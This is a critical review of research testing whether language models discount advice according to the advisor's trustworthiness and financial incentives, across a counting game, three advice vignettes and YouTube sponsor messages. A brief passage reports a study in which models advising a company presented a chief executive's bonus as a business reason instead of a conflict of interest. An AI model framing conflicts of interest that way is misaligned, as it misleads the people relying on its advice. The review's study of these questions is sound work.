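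Research on other games suggests that such details may matter. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied language models that had to pass information to one another to complete their tasks. Two smaller models, o3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, performed substantially better when the researchers hid the other agents' revenues and notices about errors. The study suggests that comparison with the other agents had triggered a defensive or competitive framing. If seeing other agents' revenues can trigger such a framing, the word "opponent" might too.

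The size of the payoffs can have a similar effect. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) had five commercial models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor substantially changed how often the models cooperated, even though it leaves the strategic problem the same. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Every correct answer in the circle game was worth $1, so that experiment can't show whether the effect of the payoff structure would persist at ten cents or a hundred dollars.

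Neither study measured belief in advice. Sharing information, cooperating in a dilemma and handing over money in an economic trust game all differ from revising an estimate. The studies show that details unrelated to the other side's motives can change how models treat other players, but they don't establish that such details produced Wu and colleagues' results.

The objection is also stronger against the difference between spied answers and advice than against the effect of payoffs. The prompt describes spied answers as accurate and advice as possibly dishonest. But "opponent" and the warning about honesty appear in both payoff conditions, so they can't by themselves explain why the models moved further in one than in the other. If anything, calling a partner an opponent should have made the difference smaller. The paragraph about payment does change between conditions. It emphasises "both"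 in the cooperative version and "nothing" for the loser in the competitive one, and a model could respond to its tone as well as its logic.

A fairly simple experiment would separate the two. Researchers could call the other player "partner", "opponent" or "the other player" under each payoff structure, and leave out the warning about honesty. If influence followed the payoffs even when the label contradicted them, the models would have to be using the rule. If it followed the label, the original result would mostly be an effect of wording.

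### New shapes and newer models

Wu and colleagues repeated the game with other pictures. They replaced the circles with a mix of shapes, including squares, triangles and stars, and used 30 pairs of colours, one for each run. To save money, they cut each run from 20 images to 10. Both models again gave more weight to spied answers than to advice, and to a partner's numbers than to a rival's. Written reasoning again tended to increase the influence of both kinds of information.

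This rules out the unlikely possibility that the results depended on something peculiar to blue and yellow circles. But the social situation stayed the same, since the models still had an "opponent" who could leave a number, honest or not, and the payoffs followed the same two rules. Any habit that the wording produced in the first version would have carried over to the second. A more informative variation would keep the circles and change the relationship, for example by paying player 1 a fee whenever player 2 adopts his number, whether or not it is correct.

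GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and no known study has repeated the game with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models may read the images so well that they have little reason to consult player 1, in which case the researchers would need a harder task to measure trust. It would also be risky to assume that the next model will behave like these two. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* reports that the same change in payoffs often pushed different models in opposite directions, and that the size of its effect depended strongly on the language of the prompt.

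## Does the pattern hold from credit-card referrals to property and medicine?

In the circle game, the other player is either a partner or a rival, but Wu and colleagues' second experiment varies motives by degrees. They gave ten language models three vignettes that Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths had written for people, in which the advisor ranges from a stranger to the listener's mother and earns anything from nothing to a large sum. Good results in all three would be stronger evidence of a general ability than distrust of a rival in a counting game, though how much stronger depends on how different the vignettes are.

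### Three stories on one plan

In the credit-card vignette, someone tells the listener that he has done a lot of research, that the new DoubleCash card is the best and that she should definitely get it, then gives her a link to the sign-up page. In the property vignette, an estate agent describes a house as an excellent fit and advises buying very soon because many other people are interested. In the medical vignette, a doctor examines the listener, diagnoses a serious fungal infection and tells her to start a new drug called Zorcidac immediately. In all three, the listener then learns that people can earn money by making such recommendations.

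| | Credit card | House | Prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Stranger, neighbour, close friend, romantic partner | Agent found online, recommended agent, agent friend, agent mother | Doctor found online, recommended doctor, doctor friend, doctor mother |
| Incentive | Bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 | Commission of 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the price | Payment of $0, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 |
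| What the influence score rates | The offer, against alternatives | The fit of the house, against alternatives | The drug's chance of being a better cure than other treatments |

Every agent in the property vignette earns a commission. On a $400,000 house, even a 1% commission is $4,000, four times the largest card bonus, and a 20% commission is $80,000. The vignette can therefore show whether a model doubts a very well-paid agent more than a modestly paid one, but not the more basic question of whether it doubts a paid agent more than an unpaid one.

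In the medical vignette, the doctor who may have taken the drug company's money also makes the diagnosis, so a suspicious patient might doubt that she has the infection at all. The models rate only how Zorcidac compares with other treatments, so the influence score doesn't measure that doubt separately.

### From ratings to a correlation

Each domain has sixteen combinations of four advisors and four incentives. Wu and colleagues asked for all sixteen influence scores in one conversation, in random order. The first question might describe a neighbour who would earn $100, and each later question asks the model to suppose that the advisor or the bonus were different. They collected the incentive scores the same way in a second conversation. The trust scores came from a third, where the questions name the advisor but no sum of money. While rating the card, a model has access to all its earlier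 ratings of it.

The researchers then correlated the influence scores with the beliefs that the rational model prescribes, given the same language model's trust and incentive scores.

They also correlated people's ratings with the language model's influence scores, which shows directly how closely the two agree. In a second comparison, they correlated people's ratings with the rational model's output, still calculated from the language model's trust and incentive scores. This second correlation doesn't use the language model's rating of the card, so it gives a rough check on whether the language model's judgments about advisors and bonuses are humanlike.

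The table gives the published averages over domains, roles and prompting methods, and separate figures for each role. In the listener role, the model reads that "you" received the recommendation, while in the assistant role it reads a user's account of receiving it. For models that answered both with and without written reasoning, each role figure is the average of the two methods.

| Model | Influence scores vs rational model | As listener | As assistant | Rational model vs people | Influence scores vs people |
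|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.876 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.923 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.889 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.901 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini | 0.716 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.869 | 0.712 |
| o1 | 0.705 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.894 | 0.861 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.608 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.813 | 0.701 |
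| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.349 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.586 | 0.550 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.326 | 0.79 | −0.14 | 0.492 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.288 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.340 | 0.266 |

The four larger models without built-in reasoning do best, and Wu and colleagues conclude that these models exercise consistent vigilance in controlled scenarios. The three small models (Llama 3.1-8B, Llama 3.2-3B and Gemma 3-4B) do much worse. They also agree poorly with people, so the researchers attribute their results to a direct lack of vigilance. But a small model that handles a 0-to-100 scale badly, or loses track during sixteen questions, would do poorly on both comparisons even if it were no more gullible.

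Llama 3.1-8B's judgments of advisors and bonuses are sensible enough that the rational model, working from them, predicts people's judgments at 0.813. But Llama's own influence scores follow the rational model at only 0.608. Its judgments of who cares about the listener and who stands to gain seem fairly good, but it seems to use them only partly when rating the card, so its failure looks at least partly like a real lack of vigilance.

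### When a user tells the story

The change of role is the experiment's cleanest test of generalisation because it alters little more than the pronouns in the prompt. With this change, the average correlation with the rational model falls by no more than 0.02 for each of the four larger non-reasoning models.

DeepSeek-R1 falls from 0.793 as a listener to −0.141 as an assistant, so its published average of 0.326 is far from its score in either role. The drops are smaller for o1 (0.763 to 0.646) and o3-mini (0.764 to 0.667). People commonly describe someone else's advice to chatbots, so a failure in the assistant role matters more than one in an artificial condition.

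As an assistant, DeepSeek-R1 still seems somewhat sensitive to the advisor's trustworthiness and incentives, although Wu and colleagues describe it as completely insensitive to them. Its influence scores in that role correlate with people's at 0.445, while a model that ignored both should score about zero. The larger change is in its trust and incentive scores. When the rational model uses those scores, its correlation with people's judgments falls from 0.823 in the listener role to 0.160 in the assistant role. Either DeepSeek-R1 judged quite differently who was benevolent and who stood to gain, or it used the rating scales differently once the user was telling the story.

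The two OpenAI models, by contrast, kept reasonable views of the advisors but applied them less consistently. The same check on opinions hardly changed for o1 (0.906 as a listener, 0.882 as an assistant) and stayed at 0.87 for o3-mini. But agreement between the models' ratings of the recommended option and people's judgments fell from 0.909 to 0.813 for o1 and from 0.772 to 0.667 for o3-mini.

The reasoning models score between 0.76 and 0.79 as listeners, about level with Gemini 2.0 Flash, so most of their difference from that model comes from the assistant role. Asking the other models to reason before answering made no significant difference to their correlations, so written reasoning doesn't seem harmful in itself. Wu and colleagues nevertheless read the results as showing that reasoning models are less vigilant.

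The procedure may also have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. To save money, the researchers ran them 10 times per condition, compared with 40 for most models and 80 for GPT-4o. An average of 10 answers has twice the random error of an average of 40. They also limited reasoning models to 750 tokens of output. If that limit covered the reasoning as well as the answer, it could have cut some answers short. The researchers do not report how often this happened. Neither problem explains why DeepSeek-R1 did well in one role and badly in the other under the same limits.

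Failing this test is more informative than passing it. DeepSeek-R1's collapse is good evidence that its success as a listener didn't reflect a general ability to weigh motives, because nothing relevant to motives had changed. GPT-4o's stability shows that its success is less fragile. But a model that had only learned to associate "stranger" and "$1,000" with low ratings would be just as stable, because both expressions remain in the prompt when "you" becomes "I".

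### How hard is it to reach 0.9?

To judge how close a correlation of 0.911 is to ideal, we can use the earlier two-card example to estimate how well a much cruder listener could do. Suppose the four advisors have benevolence of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the four possible bonuses for recommending card A are worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 to them. The Bayesian calculation then gives sixteen beliefs that A is the better card, one for each pairing of advisor and bonus, ranging from 0.25 to 0.49.

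Suppose a listener does no Bayesian reasoning and just subtracts the bonus from the advisor's benevolence. Her sixteen ratings correlate with the Bayesian beliefs at 0.93. The correlation is still 0.73 if she ignores the bonus and considers only the speaker, and 0.65 if she considers only the bonus. The values are invented and the full rational model has more parameters, so these correlations are illustrations rather than thresholds. Even so, a correlation around 0.7, like those of o1 and o3-mini, could come from a rater who ignores either the bonus or the speaker.

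Given the results in the table, the models could therefore be following a simple rule: trust advisors more if they are close to the listener and less if they are paid. In the studies with people, only the shared-payoff vignettes clearly distinguished such a rule from the rational model.

Wu and colleagues did not test the models in a shared-payoff condition, though this would have required little more than changing the paragraph about the reward. Higher ratings would be ambiguous, since a shared bonus also makes the card a better deal. But if a model kept lowering its ratings as the shared bonus grew, that would show it was applying a fixed discount. Nobody yet knows whether GPT-4o does this.

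The published results also include only correlations, not average influence scores, so a reader cannot tell whether GPT-4o takes two points or forty off a card when a stranger earns $1,000 from it. Someone choosing a model to vet financial offers would probably want that figure first.

### Do three domains make three tests?

A model could plausibly treat advisors differently in credit cards, property and medicine. For example, it might have learned to be wary of sales commissions but to defer to doctors, whoever pays them. High correlations in every domain would be evidence against that.

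The vignettes all have the same structure. An advisor strongly recommends one option, a separate passage discloses the advisor's financial incentive, and the model compares the option with alternatives. The property and medical vignettes even use the same list of advisors (someone found online, someone recommended, a friend and a mother), with "agent" replaced by "doctor". Any association that lowers ratings for "found online" and raises them for "mother" would carry over from one to the other, as would a habit of deducting points for larger sums. A model could therefore succeed in both without knowing how estate agents or drug companies influence people.

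Wu and colleagues report only averages over the three domains, so their figures don't show whether the models succeeded in both property and medicine. If these are plain averages of the domain correlations, GPT-4o's correlation in its weakest domain must be at least 0.73 (3 × 0.911 − 2, since no correlation can exceed 1), which rules out a collapse in any domain. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash allows a correlation as low as 0.36 in one domain.

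A claim about three domains needs a separate result for each, because an average can hide a weak one. *Trust, but Don't Verify* asked models to review claims that contained statistically impossible figures, and recorded how often they identified the specific flaw. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 70%, but it identified the flaw every time in a claim about customer retention, 96% of the time in one about disease prevalence, and only 15% of the time in one about advertising returns. The advertising flaw took specialist knowledge to spot, and the task concerned statistics rather than motives, so these results are not evidence of how Gemini treats doctors.

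Rating all sixteen advisors in one conversation also makes the task easier. By the third or fourth question, a model can detect that only the person and the sum of money change, and that the researcher presumably expects the answers to change with them. It can then place each new advisor relative to the earlier ones, putting the stranger paid $1,000 below the stranger paid $100. A model might do this perfectly and still fail to adjust its belief when the only advisor is a paid stranger.

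Wu and colleagues reasonably chose this design for calibration, since a lone rating of 60 is hard to interpret. People also judged all sixteen combinations, so the design doesn't favour the models when they are compared with people. But advice seldom comes from sixteen advisors at once. A second run with one advisor per conversation would show how much of the 0.911 depends on the contrast between advisors. The researchers did use separate conversations for their test on sponsored messages, but that test also changed the text, the advisors and the information about payment.

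### What agreement with people adds

The influence scores of the four larger non-reasoning models have correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with people's ratings. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the models' trust judgments are sensible. The prompts contain no human ratings to copy, and a high correlation depends on the relative sizes of the differences as well as their order. If a model's scores were equal for partners and friends and zero for everyone else, they would correlate less well with people's ratings.

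However, the agreement does not show how the models reach their ratings. The subtraction rule also describes people's ratings well in these vignettes, so a language model that applied it to humanlike opinions of neighbours and mothers could match those ratings closely.

Wu and colleagues also say that the larger models are more humanlike than rational. People's ratings correlate better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's influence scores (0.941) than with the rational model's output based on Claude's trust and incentive scores (0.889). They suggest the models may have picked up heuristics or biases that people use when they evaluate advice. The pattern appears in more than 90% of the conditions for these four models, though Llama 3.3-70B's averages are nearly equal. For the small models, it appears in three of twelve conditions in the researchers' own breakdown, although they say it never does.

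The gap seems at least as likely to arise because the rational model in this comparison uses Claude's opinions of the advisors, which may differ from people's. Claude could have a slightly different view of how much a neighbour cares, or of how welcome $100 would be. When the model used participants' own opinions, it predicted their average judgments almost perfectly, which leaves little for a shared human bias to explain.

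Wu and colleagues report that models respond more rationally to differences in the size of the incentive than to differences between advisors. To measure the response to incentives, they calculate a correlation for each of the four advisors, varying only the amount of money, and average the results. The larger non-reasoning models average between 0.970 and 0.996. But each correlation uses only four points, so almost any set of ratings that falls steadily as the bonus rises will produce a high correlation.

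For differences between advisors, the paper reports a "cross-character" correlation, with values from 0.445 to 0.966. All 22 values are identical, condition by condition, to the correlations with human ratings that it lists elsewhere. This suggests that the two are the same measure, which fits the paper's definition of the cross-character correlation as a global correlation across all characters and incentives. It therefore combines the effects of the advisor and the money and does not isolate sensitivity to the advisor.

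The paper's conclusion may still be partly right. As a listener, DeepSeek-R1 scores 0.995 within advisors but only 0.841 over all sixteen combinations, so it must compare advisors with one another differently from the way people do. The difference could be in how much it generally trusts each advisor, or in how strongly the money affects that trust. Distinguishing between these would require a correlation across the four advisors at a fixed bonus, which the paper does not report.

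### Newer models and other subjects

All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025. Repeating the experiments on current models, or with advisors outside finance, property and medicine, would help a good deal. The preprint *Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) appears to offer such a repetition. It moves the experiments to translation teaching, with tutors in place of friends and strangers, and proposes a prompting method that is supposed to make models more vigilant.

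The preprint's results cannot count as a replication, because all thirty of its correlations, three for each of the same ten models, match those of Wu and colleagues to three decimal places. Even an exact rerun of the original vignettes would not match this closely, since the models' answers vary randomly at temperature 1, and the preprint supposedly used different vignettes. Its figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on authentic language tutorials also match those Wu and colleagues obtained from YouTube sponsorships. The simplest explanation is that the baseline figures come from the earlier paper, not from new tests.

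Chen and colleagues also report correlations with human judgments of the tutors without describing any human participants. They don't name the language model that produced the answers in the row for their own method, which has the highest correlations. Even if that row is genuine, a score of 0.937 on tutors can't show an improvement over 0.911 on credit cards and houses. The preprint adds no evidence about whether trust judgments carry over to teaching.

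No other repetition of the vignettes seems to be available, but a few studies of newer models touch on related questions. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) told two reasoning models which answer a predictor had picked on a multiple-choice question and how often the predictor was right. With four options, a predictor who is right 25% of the time does no better than chance and should be ignored, while the answer of one who is never right should be avoided. Both models moved substantially towards the predictor's answer in both cases, and a stated accuracy of 1% moved them further than one of 5%.

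That experiment concerns accuracy, and the predictor has no motive to mislead anyone, but it bears on the objection about the single conversation. In the vignettes, most models order four bonuses almost perfectly when they can compare them side by side. The two models in the predictor study were given a plain number describing the source, but they did not keep low values in order.

Putting a value on an incentive is also different from treating it as a reason for doubt. In one trial in *Loyalty Capture* (2026), where language models advise a company, a model reasoned that ending a research programme would save $75,000, push operating income above a target and so qualify the chief executive for a $250,000 bonus. *Loyalty Capture* finds that models can mention such a bonus openly and present it as a business reason for a decision instead of a conflict of interest. This isn't a failure of vigilance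 towards an advisor, because the models are giving the advice, but it suggests that a model might score an advisor's incentive sensibly and still not discount the advice appropriately.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* comes closest to a test of motives on newer models, including GPT-5.4 and three Claude 4.5 models. It used workplace discussions in venture capital, marketing and public health, and varied whether the sources disclosed a conflict of interest. The disclosures were mild and mentioned no payment. In one, an analyst remarked that he built his forecasting model when he first found the company. When the study breaks down how much each source influenced the models, it averages over trials with and without a disclosure. Splitting those trials would show whether a stated interest lowers these models' belief in a source, but not how they would respond to a $1,000 bonus.

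## Do the judgments hold up on real sponsored messages?

The vignettes state exactly what the advisor earns and little else. In a sponsored message on YouTube, the presenter explains what a product does, how he uses it and which discount code to enter, but usually not what the sponsor paid him. In their third experiment, Wu and colleagues tested whether models' ratings of products in such messages still follow the rational model. The ratings mostly did not, and the three models that had averaged about 0.85 to 0.91 in the vignettes scored below 0.2.

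### From a video to three ratings

The researchers took the sponsored messages from SponsorBlock, a dataset that marks where sponsor segments start and stop in YouTube videos. They picked 300 videos at random and collected each one's title, channel name, channel description and sponsor segment transcript. The products included NordVPN, a service for private internet connections, and AG1, a nutrition brand.

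A model may already be biased for or against a brand such as NordVPN, so the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite every transcript without brand or product names. They told it to keep the tone, structure and enthusiasm of the original. However, the examples in its instructions add words of praise that the original sentences don't contain. They replace "NordVPN" with "a leading virtual private network service" and "Squarespace" with "a popular website-building platform". If GPT-4o followed these examples, it added praise that the presenter never gave, which could affect a product's rating whatever the presenter's motives were.

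The models then gave the same three kinds of rating as in the vignettes, but the incentive score now measured how good the sponsorship deal was for the YouTuber. The prompt for the trust score left out the sponsor message, so the models could judge only from the video's title and the channel's name and description. They gave each rating of each video in a separate conversation.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B each took the roles of listener and assistant, with and without written reasoning, for a total of twelve conditions. The models rated each video once per condition, at temperature 0. As before, the researchers correlated the influence scores with the rational model's prescribed beliefs.

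Wu and colleagues also repeated the ratings with a steering prompt, a sentence at the end of the prompt that tells the model to consider why the channel is recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". The table shows the correlations with and without that sentence. Its last two columns cover only the shortest and longest quarters of the transcripts, both with the steering prompt. An asterisk marks a gain that they report as statistically significant.

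| Model, role and method | Default | Steering prompt | Shortest quarter, steered | Longest quarter, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, listener, reasoning | 0.024 | 0.137* | 0.247 | −0.098 |
| GPT-4o, listener, direct | 0.121 | 0.234* | 0.386 | −0.001 |
| GPT-4o, assistant, reasoning | 0.008 | 0.143* | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o, assistant, direct | −0.006 | 0.312* | 0.303 | 0.075 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, listener, reasoning | 0.033 | 0.215* | 0.000 | 0.000 |
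| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, listener, direct | 0.094 | 0.200* | 0.304 | 0.000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assistant, reasoning | 0.190 | 0.214 | 0.301 | 0.224 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assistant, direct | 0.119 | 0.283* | 0.232 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, listener, reasoning | −0.011 | 0.029 | 0.142 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, listener, direct | 0.062 | 0.104 | 0.178 | 0.080 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, assistant, reasoning | 0.032 | 0.152* | 0.191 | 0.027 |
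| Llama 3.3-70B, assistant, direct | 0.098 | 0.126 | 0.157 | 0.093 |

The twelve default correlations range from −0.011 to 0.190 and average 0.06. With 300 videos, a correlation below about 0.11 could plausibly be due to chance, and only three of the twelve reach that level. Even the highest accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the ratings.

These figures don't show that the models believed the advertisements. A model could show deep distrust by rating every sponsored product at about 20 and still have a correlation near zero. No people rated the 300 products, so nobody knows how closely human ratings would follow the rational model here. Even in the vignettes, individual participants' ratings had an average correlation of only .60 with the rational model.

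### Does the extra text distract the models?

Wu and colleagues suggest that natural transcripts contain a lot of information that distracts models from the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. As evidence, they report that the rational model fits the shortest quarter of transcripts better than the longest quarter in ten of the twelve conditions. In the other two, both correlations are zero.

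Each quarter contains about 75 messages, so the individual comparisons are weak. Two correlations from samples of that size have to differ by roughly 0.32 to be significant by a standard test, and only GPT-4o's two comparisons as a listener differ by that much. The direction is consistent, but all twelve conditions use the same videos, so they are not independent confirmations.

The researchers also didn't control message length. A YouTuber who talks for longer probably gives more details about the product, and perhaps tells a story about using it. Longer messages may also come from different kinds of channel or advertise different kinds of product. Any of these differences could weaken the fit even if length itself had no effect. A better experiment would lengthen one message with sentences unrelated to the product or the sponsorship.

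Transcript length also explains little of the drop in correlation from the vignettes. With the steering prompt, the correlations average 0.20 for the shortest quarter of transcripts and 0.18 for all 300 videos. If length were the main problem, the correlations for the short transcripts should have been much closer to 0.9. Distraction could still matter, because even a short sponsor message contains plenty besides the YouTuber's motives, but the comparison by length supports that only modestly.

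### What if the advisors' motives hardly differ?

The advisors in the vignettes include a stranger and a mother, and their bonuses range from $0 to $1,000. In the YouTube sample, every speaker is sponsored and none knows the viewer. The messages don't state amounts, so a language model has to estimate what each deal was worth. If it estimates that almost every YouTuber was very pleased with the money, its incentive scores will be nearly identical. The rational model will then prescribe similar beliefs for all 300 products, leaving little variation for the influence scores to correlate with.

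Statisticians call this restriction of range. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) gives an example from software that predicts how people will rate audio quality. The correlation between its predictions and people's ratings changes markedly, and is typically lower, when calculated only on recordings within a narrow band of quality.

A standard formula gives the size of the effect. If r is the correlation over the wide range and u is the narrower spread divided by the wider one, the correlation over the narrow range is

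r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

At r = 0.9, a straight line accounts for 81% of the variation in the ratings, and the other 19% is scatter around the line. Halving the spread of the prescribed beliefs (u = 0.5) cuts the variation along the line to a quarter, from 81 parts to about 20, but leaves the 19 parts of scatter unchanged. The line then accounts for 52% of the total variation, so the correlation falls to 0.72, the square root of 0.52. It falls to 0.46 with a quarter of the original spread and to 0.20 with a tenth.

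Restricted range would therefore have to be severe to explain the low correlations alone. If the prescribed beliefs in the vignettes typically lay 20 points from their average, those for the YouTubers would have to lie within about 2 points of theirs to lower the correlation to 0.20. To lower it to the default average of 0.06, the spread would have to be about 3% of that in the vignettes.

The formula assumes that the same straight line describes the whole range and the scatter around it is equally wide everywhere. *Predictive validities* (2009), which criticises the use of such corrections for admissions tests, adds that the errors must be independent and warns against trusting the results until these assumptions are tested. Applying the formula here also treats the YouTube messages as a narrow subset of the vignettes, although the text, advisors and products all differ. The calculation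 only illustrates how restricted the range would have to be to explain the fall. A reanalysis would need the actual spread of the prescribed beliefs in both experiments, which Wu and colleagues don't report.

The six zeros in the table suggest that the spread was sometimes tiny. The paper gives them as numbers like −0.000000000000000167, and real ratings of 75 videos would almost never produce a correlation that close to zero. Software typically returns such a number when one of the two sets of figures is constant and only rounding errors are left to correlate. The belief prescribed by the rational model could have been the same for every video in those groups, for example if the model's fitted precision was zero. That would also explain why GPT-4o, as an assistant with written reasoning, has a correlation of 0.143 over all the videos but zero in both the shortest and longest quarters. Wu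 and colleagues don't comment on the zeros. If this explanation is right, those entries can't be used to judge the effect of length.

### Different products, rated once

In each vignette, the product stays the same while the advisor and the incentive change. The YouTube sample has many products, and a sensible viewer should rate some higher than others whoever is promoting them, since a message might mention a free trial or a high price. But the rational model starts with the same expectation for every product and adjusts it only for the YouTuber's benevolence and incentive.

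A model could therefore adjust for motives perfectly and still score badly. Suppose its adjustments have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2 points, and its opinions of the products have a standard deviation of 10 points and are unrelated to the motives. Its influence scores would then correlate with the prescribed beliefs at 2/√(2² + 10²) = 0.20.

Differences between products also mean that the range of prescribed beliefs needn't narrow as much to produce a low correlation. Suppose the prescribed beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points in the vignettes. A correlation of 0.9 then implies scatter of about 10 points. If the scatter stays the same on YouTube, but the standard deviation of the prescribed beliefs falls to 5 points and opinions of the products add variation with a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation falls to 0.22. These numbers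 are invented, but they seem plausible for a set of products that includes both mobile games and online therapy.

This explanation overlaps with Wu and colleagues' own, since in both the details of the product outweigh the speaker's motives. The two explanations differ on whether the models are making a mistake. The correlation falls whether a model ignores the sponsorship because the message is long and lively, which would be a mistake, or gives a higher rating to a product with a money-back guarantee, which need not be. Wu and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the models may have considered the speaker's competence, which the rational model leaves out. A channel about computers might deserve more belief than a cookery channel when it recommends software, even if both presenters are equally selfish.

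Noise in the ratings would lower the correlation further. The researchers averaged most models' vignette scores over 40 runs, but here each influence score is a single answer. Even at temperature 0, that answer can depend on minor wording choices, such as whether the prompt asks about "quality" or "value". Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, explains the formula Charles Spearman published for this problem in 1904. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by each measurement's correlation with what it is supposed to measure. If both of those correlations are 0.7, a true correlation of 0.9 appears as 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.44.

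The vignettes had a large advantage in this respect. Reliability is the share of variation in a set of scores that isn't noise. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.2, the average of 40 such ratings with independent errors has a reliability of 0.91.

Correcting the YouTube figures in this way requires knowing how noisy they are. *Measured or Real?* (2026) proposes a procedure for correcting model-generated scores. It estimates reliability from repeated ratings of the same item, and makes no correction when the estimate can't be distinguished from zero. Wu and colleagues have only one rating per video and condition. They would have to collect more and reword the question each time, because repeating the same prompt at temperature 0 would produce nearly identical answers and make the ratings look more reliable than they are.

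The models give the trust scores without seeing the sponsor message, so these scores can't reflect what the message reveals about the presenter. If a YouTuber admits that a product has an annoying flaw, viewers may reasonably decide that he cares about them and believe the rest of what he says. The admission can raise the influence score but not the trust score. Every prompt still includes the channel's name, however. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* argues that models have latent preferences among named sources, and that these affect which information they select and present. A model might therefore favour a well-known channel for reasons unrelated to how much the presenter cares about viewers.

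Finally, the model rates each video in isolation, without the side-by-side comparison that the vignettes allowed.

Some fairly inexpensive experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Sponsors often pay many channels to promote the same product, so researchers could compare ratings of one product across channels. They could also add a sentence to a transcript saying that the YouTuber received $500, $50,000 or nothing, and keep the rest the same. The unpaid version matters most, because without it the experiment can't show whether sponsorship lowers a model's belief in a recommendation at all.

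### What the steering prompt shows

The steering prompt raises the average correlation from 0.06 to 0.18. The largest gain, from −0.006 to 0.312, is for GPT-4o acting as an assistant without written reasoning. Wu and colleagues report significant gains in eight of the twelve conditions: all four for GPT-4o, three for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one for Llama 3.3-70B.

The researchers used Fisher's r-to-z test, which rescales two correlations before comparing them. In the ordinary two-sided test for separate samples of 300, a difference must be about 0.16 to be significant, and only three of the eight gains are that large. Both prompts used the same videos, so a version of the test that accounted for the pairing might detect smaller gains. The researchers don't say whether they used one. The correlation rises in all twelve conditions, so some improvement seems likely, but its size in any one condition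 is uncertain.

The researchers tried two other additions, on GPT-4o only. In one, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, they asked the model what the speaker's goals might be. In the other, they asked whether the recommendation might be biased and which motivations or incentives could be shaping it. Averaged over the four conditions, GPT-4o's correlation is 0.04 by default, 0.06 with the Gricean prompt, 0.12 with the bias prompt and 0.21 with the original steering prompt.

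The original prompt isn't best everywhere. When GPT-4o is an assistant and writes out its reasoning, the correlation is 0.179 with the Gricean prompt and 0.143 with the original. Without written reasoning, the Gricean prompt leaves the correlation slightly below zero in both roles. The bias prompt also lowers one of the four correlations, from 0.121 to 0.090, although Wu and colleagues describe its increases as consistent across all prompting methods. It is unclear why a question about the speaker's goals should help only when the model reasons in writing, and with one rating per video, some of this pattern may be due to chance.

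The improvement is evidence against the view that the transcripts lack the necessary information. The videos and products are the same with and without the steering prompt, so the models can apparently relate their product ratings to motives better than they do by default. On Millière and Rathkopf's account, this would fit a capacity that some auxiliary factor normally hides. But if vigilance includes noticing when motives matter, the steering prompt supplies part of what the test is supposed to measure.

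The gain could also come from changes in the trust and incentive scores, because the researchers added the sentence to all three rating prompts. The trust prompt changes most, since it doesn't mention a product by default, but with the extra sentence the model learns that the channel is recommending one. The steered trust score may therefore be a better measure of how the model sees the recommendation, in which case the correlation would rise even if the model used its opinion of the YouTuber no better than before. The sentence may also make the model answer all three questions by judging how pushy the channel seems, which would make the scores correlate even if the model didn't weigh benevolence against incentive.

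Researchers could check this by using the default trust and incentive scores to predict the steered influence scores. If the fit still improved, the models would be making better use of the judgments they already made by default. A control sentence telling the model to consider, for example, the product's features would show whether mentioning motives matters or whether any extra instruction helps.

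Even the best correlation with steering leaves about 90% of the variation in the ratings unexplained. That may be less of a problem than it sounds, because products differ so much, but the correlation is still far too weak to show that the models had the ability seen in the vignettes all along.

Without the steering prompt, written reasoning doesn't improve the correlations, which average 0.05 with it and 0.08 without it. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for web agents, which are models that operate websites for a user. It tested six leading models on pages with nudges, which are design features that steer a choice without forbidding any option. The agents were highly susceptible, and additional reasoning changed which type of nudge influenced them most but didn't make them immune.

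### Advertisements on shopping pages

No later study seems to have repeated the YouTube experiment with newer models, but researchers have tested how models treat advertisements in other settings. The most useful of these tests is a shopping experiment, because it includes unpaid listings for comparison, which the YouTube sample lacks. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose one of eight products on a mock shopping page. They generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines. In each version they shuffled the products, varied the prices and reviews, and randomly marked some listings "Sponsored".

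All three models chose a product less often when it had the sponsored tag. The tag lowered a 10% chance of selection to 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0% with GPT-4.1 and 7.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the researchers assigned the tags at random, the quality of the products can't explain the drop. The models also saw all eight products together, which avoids the problem of rating each one in isolation.

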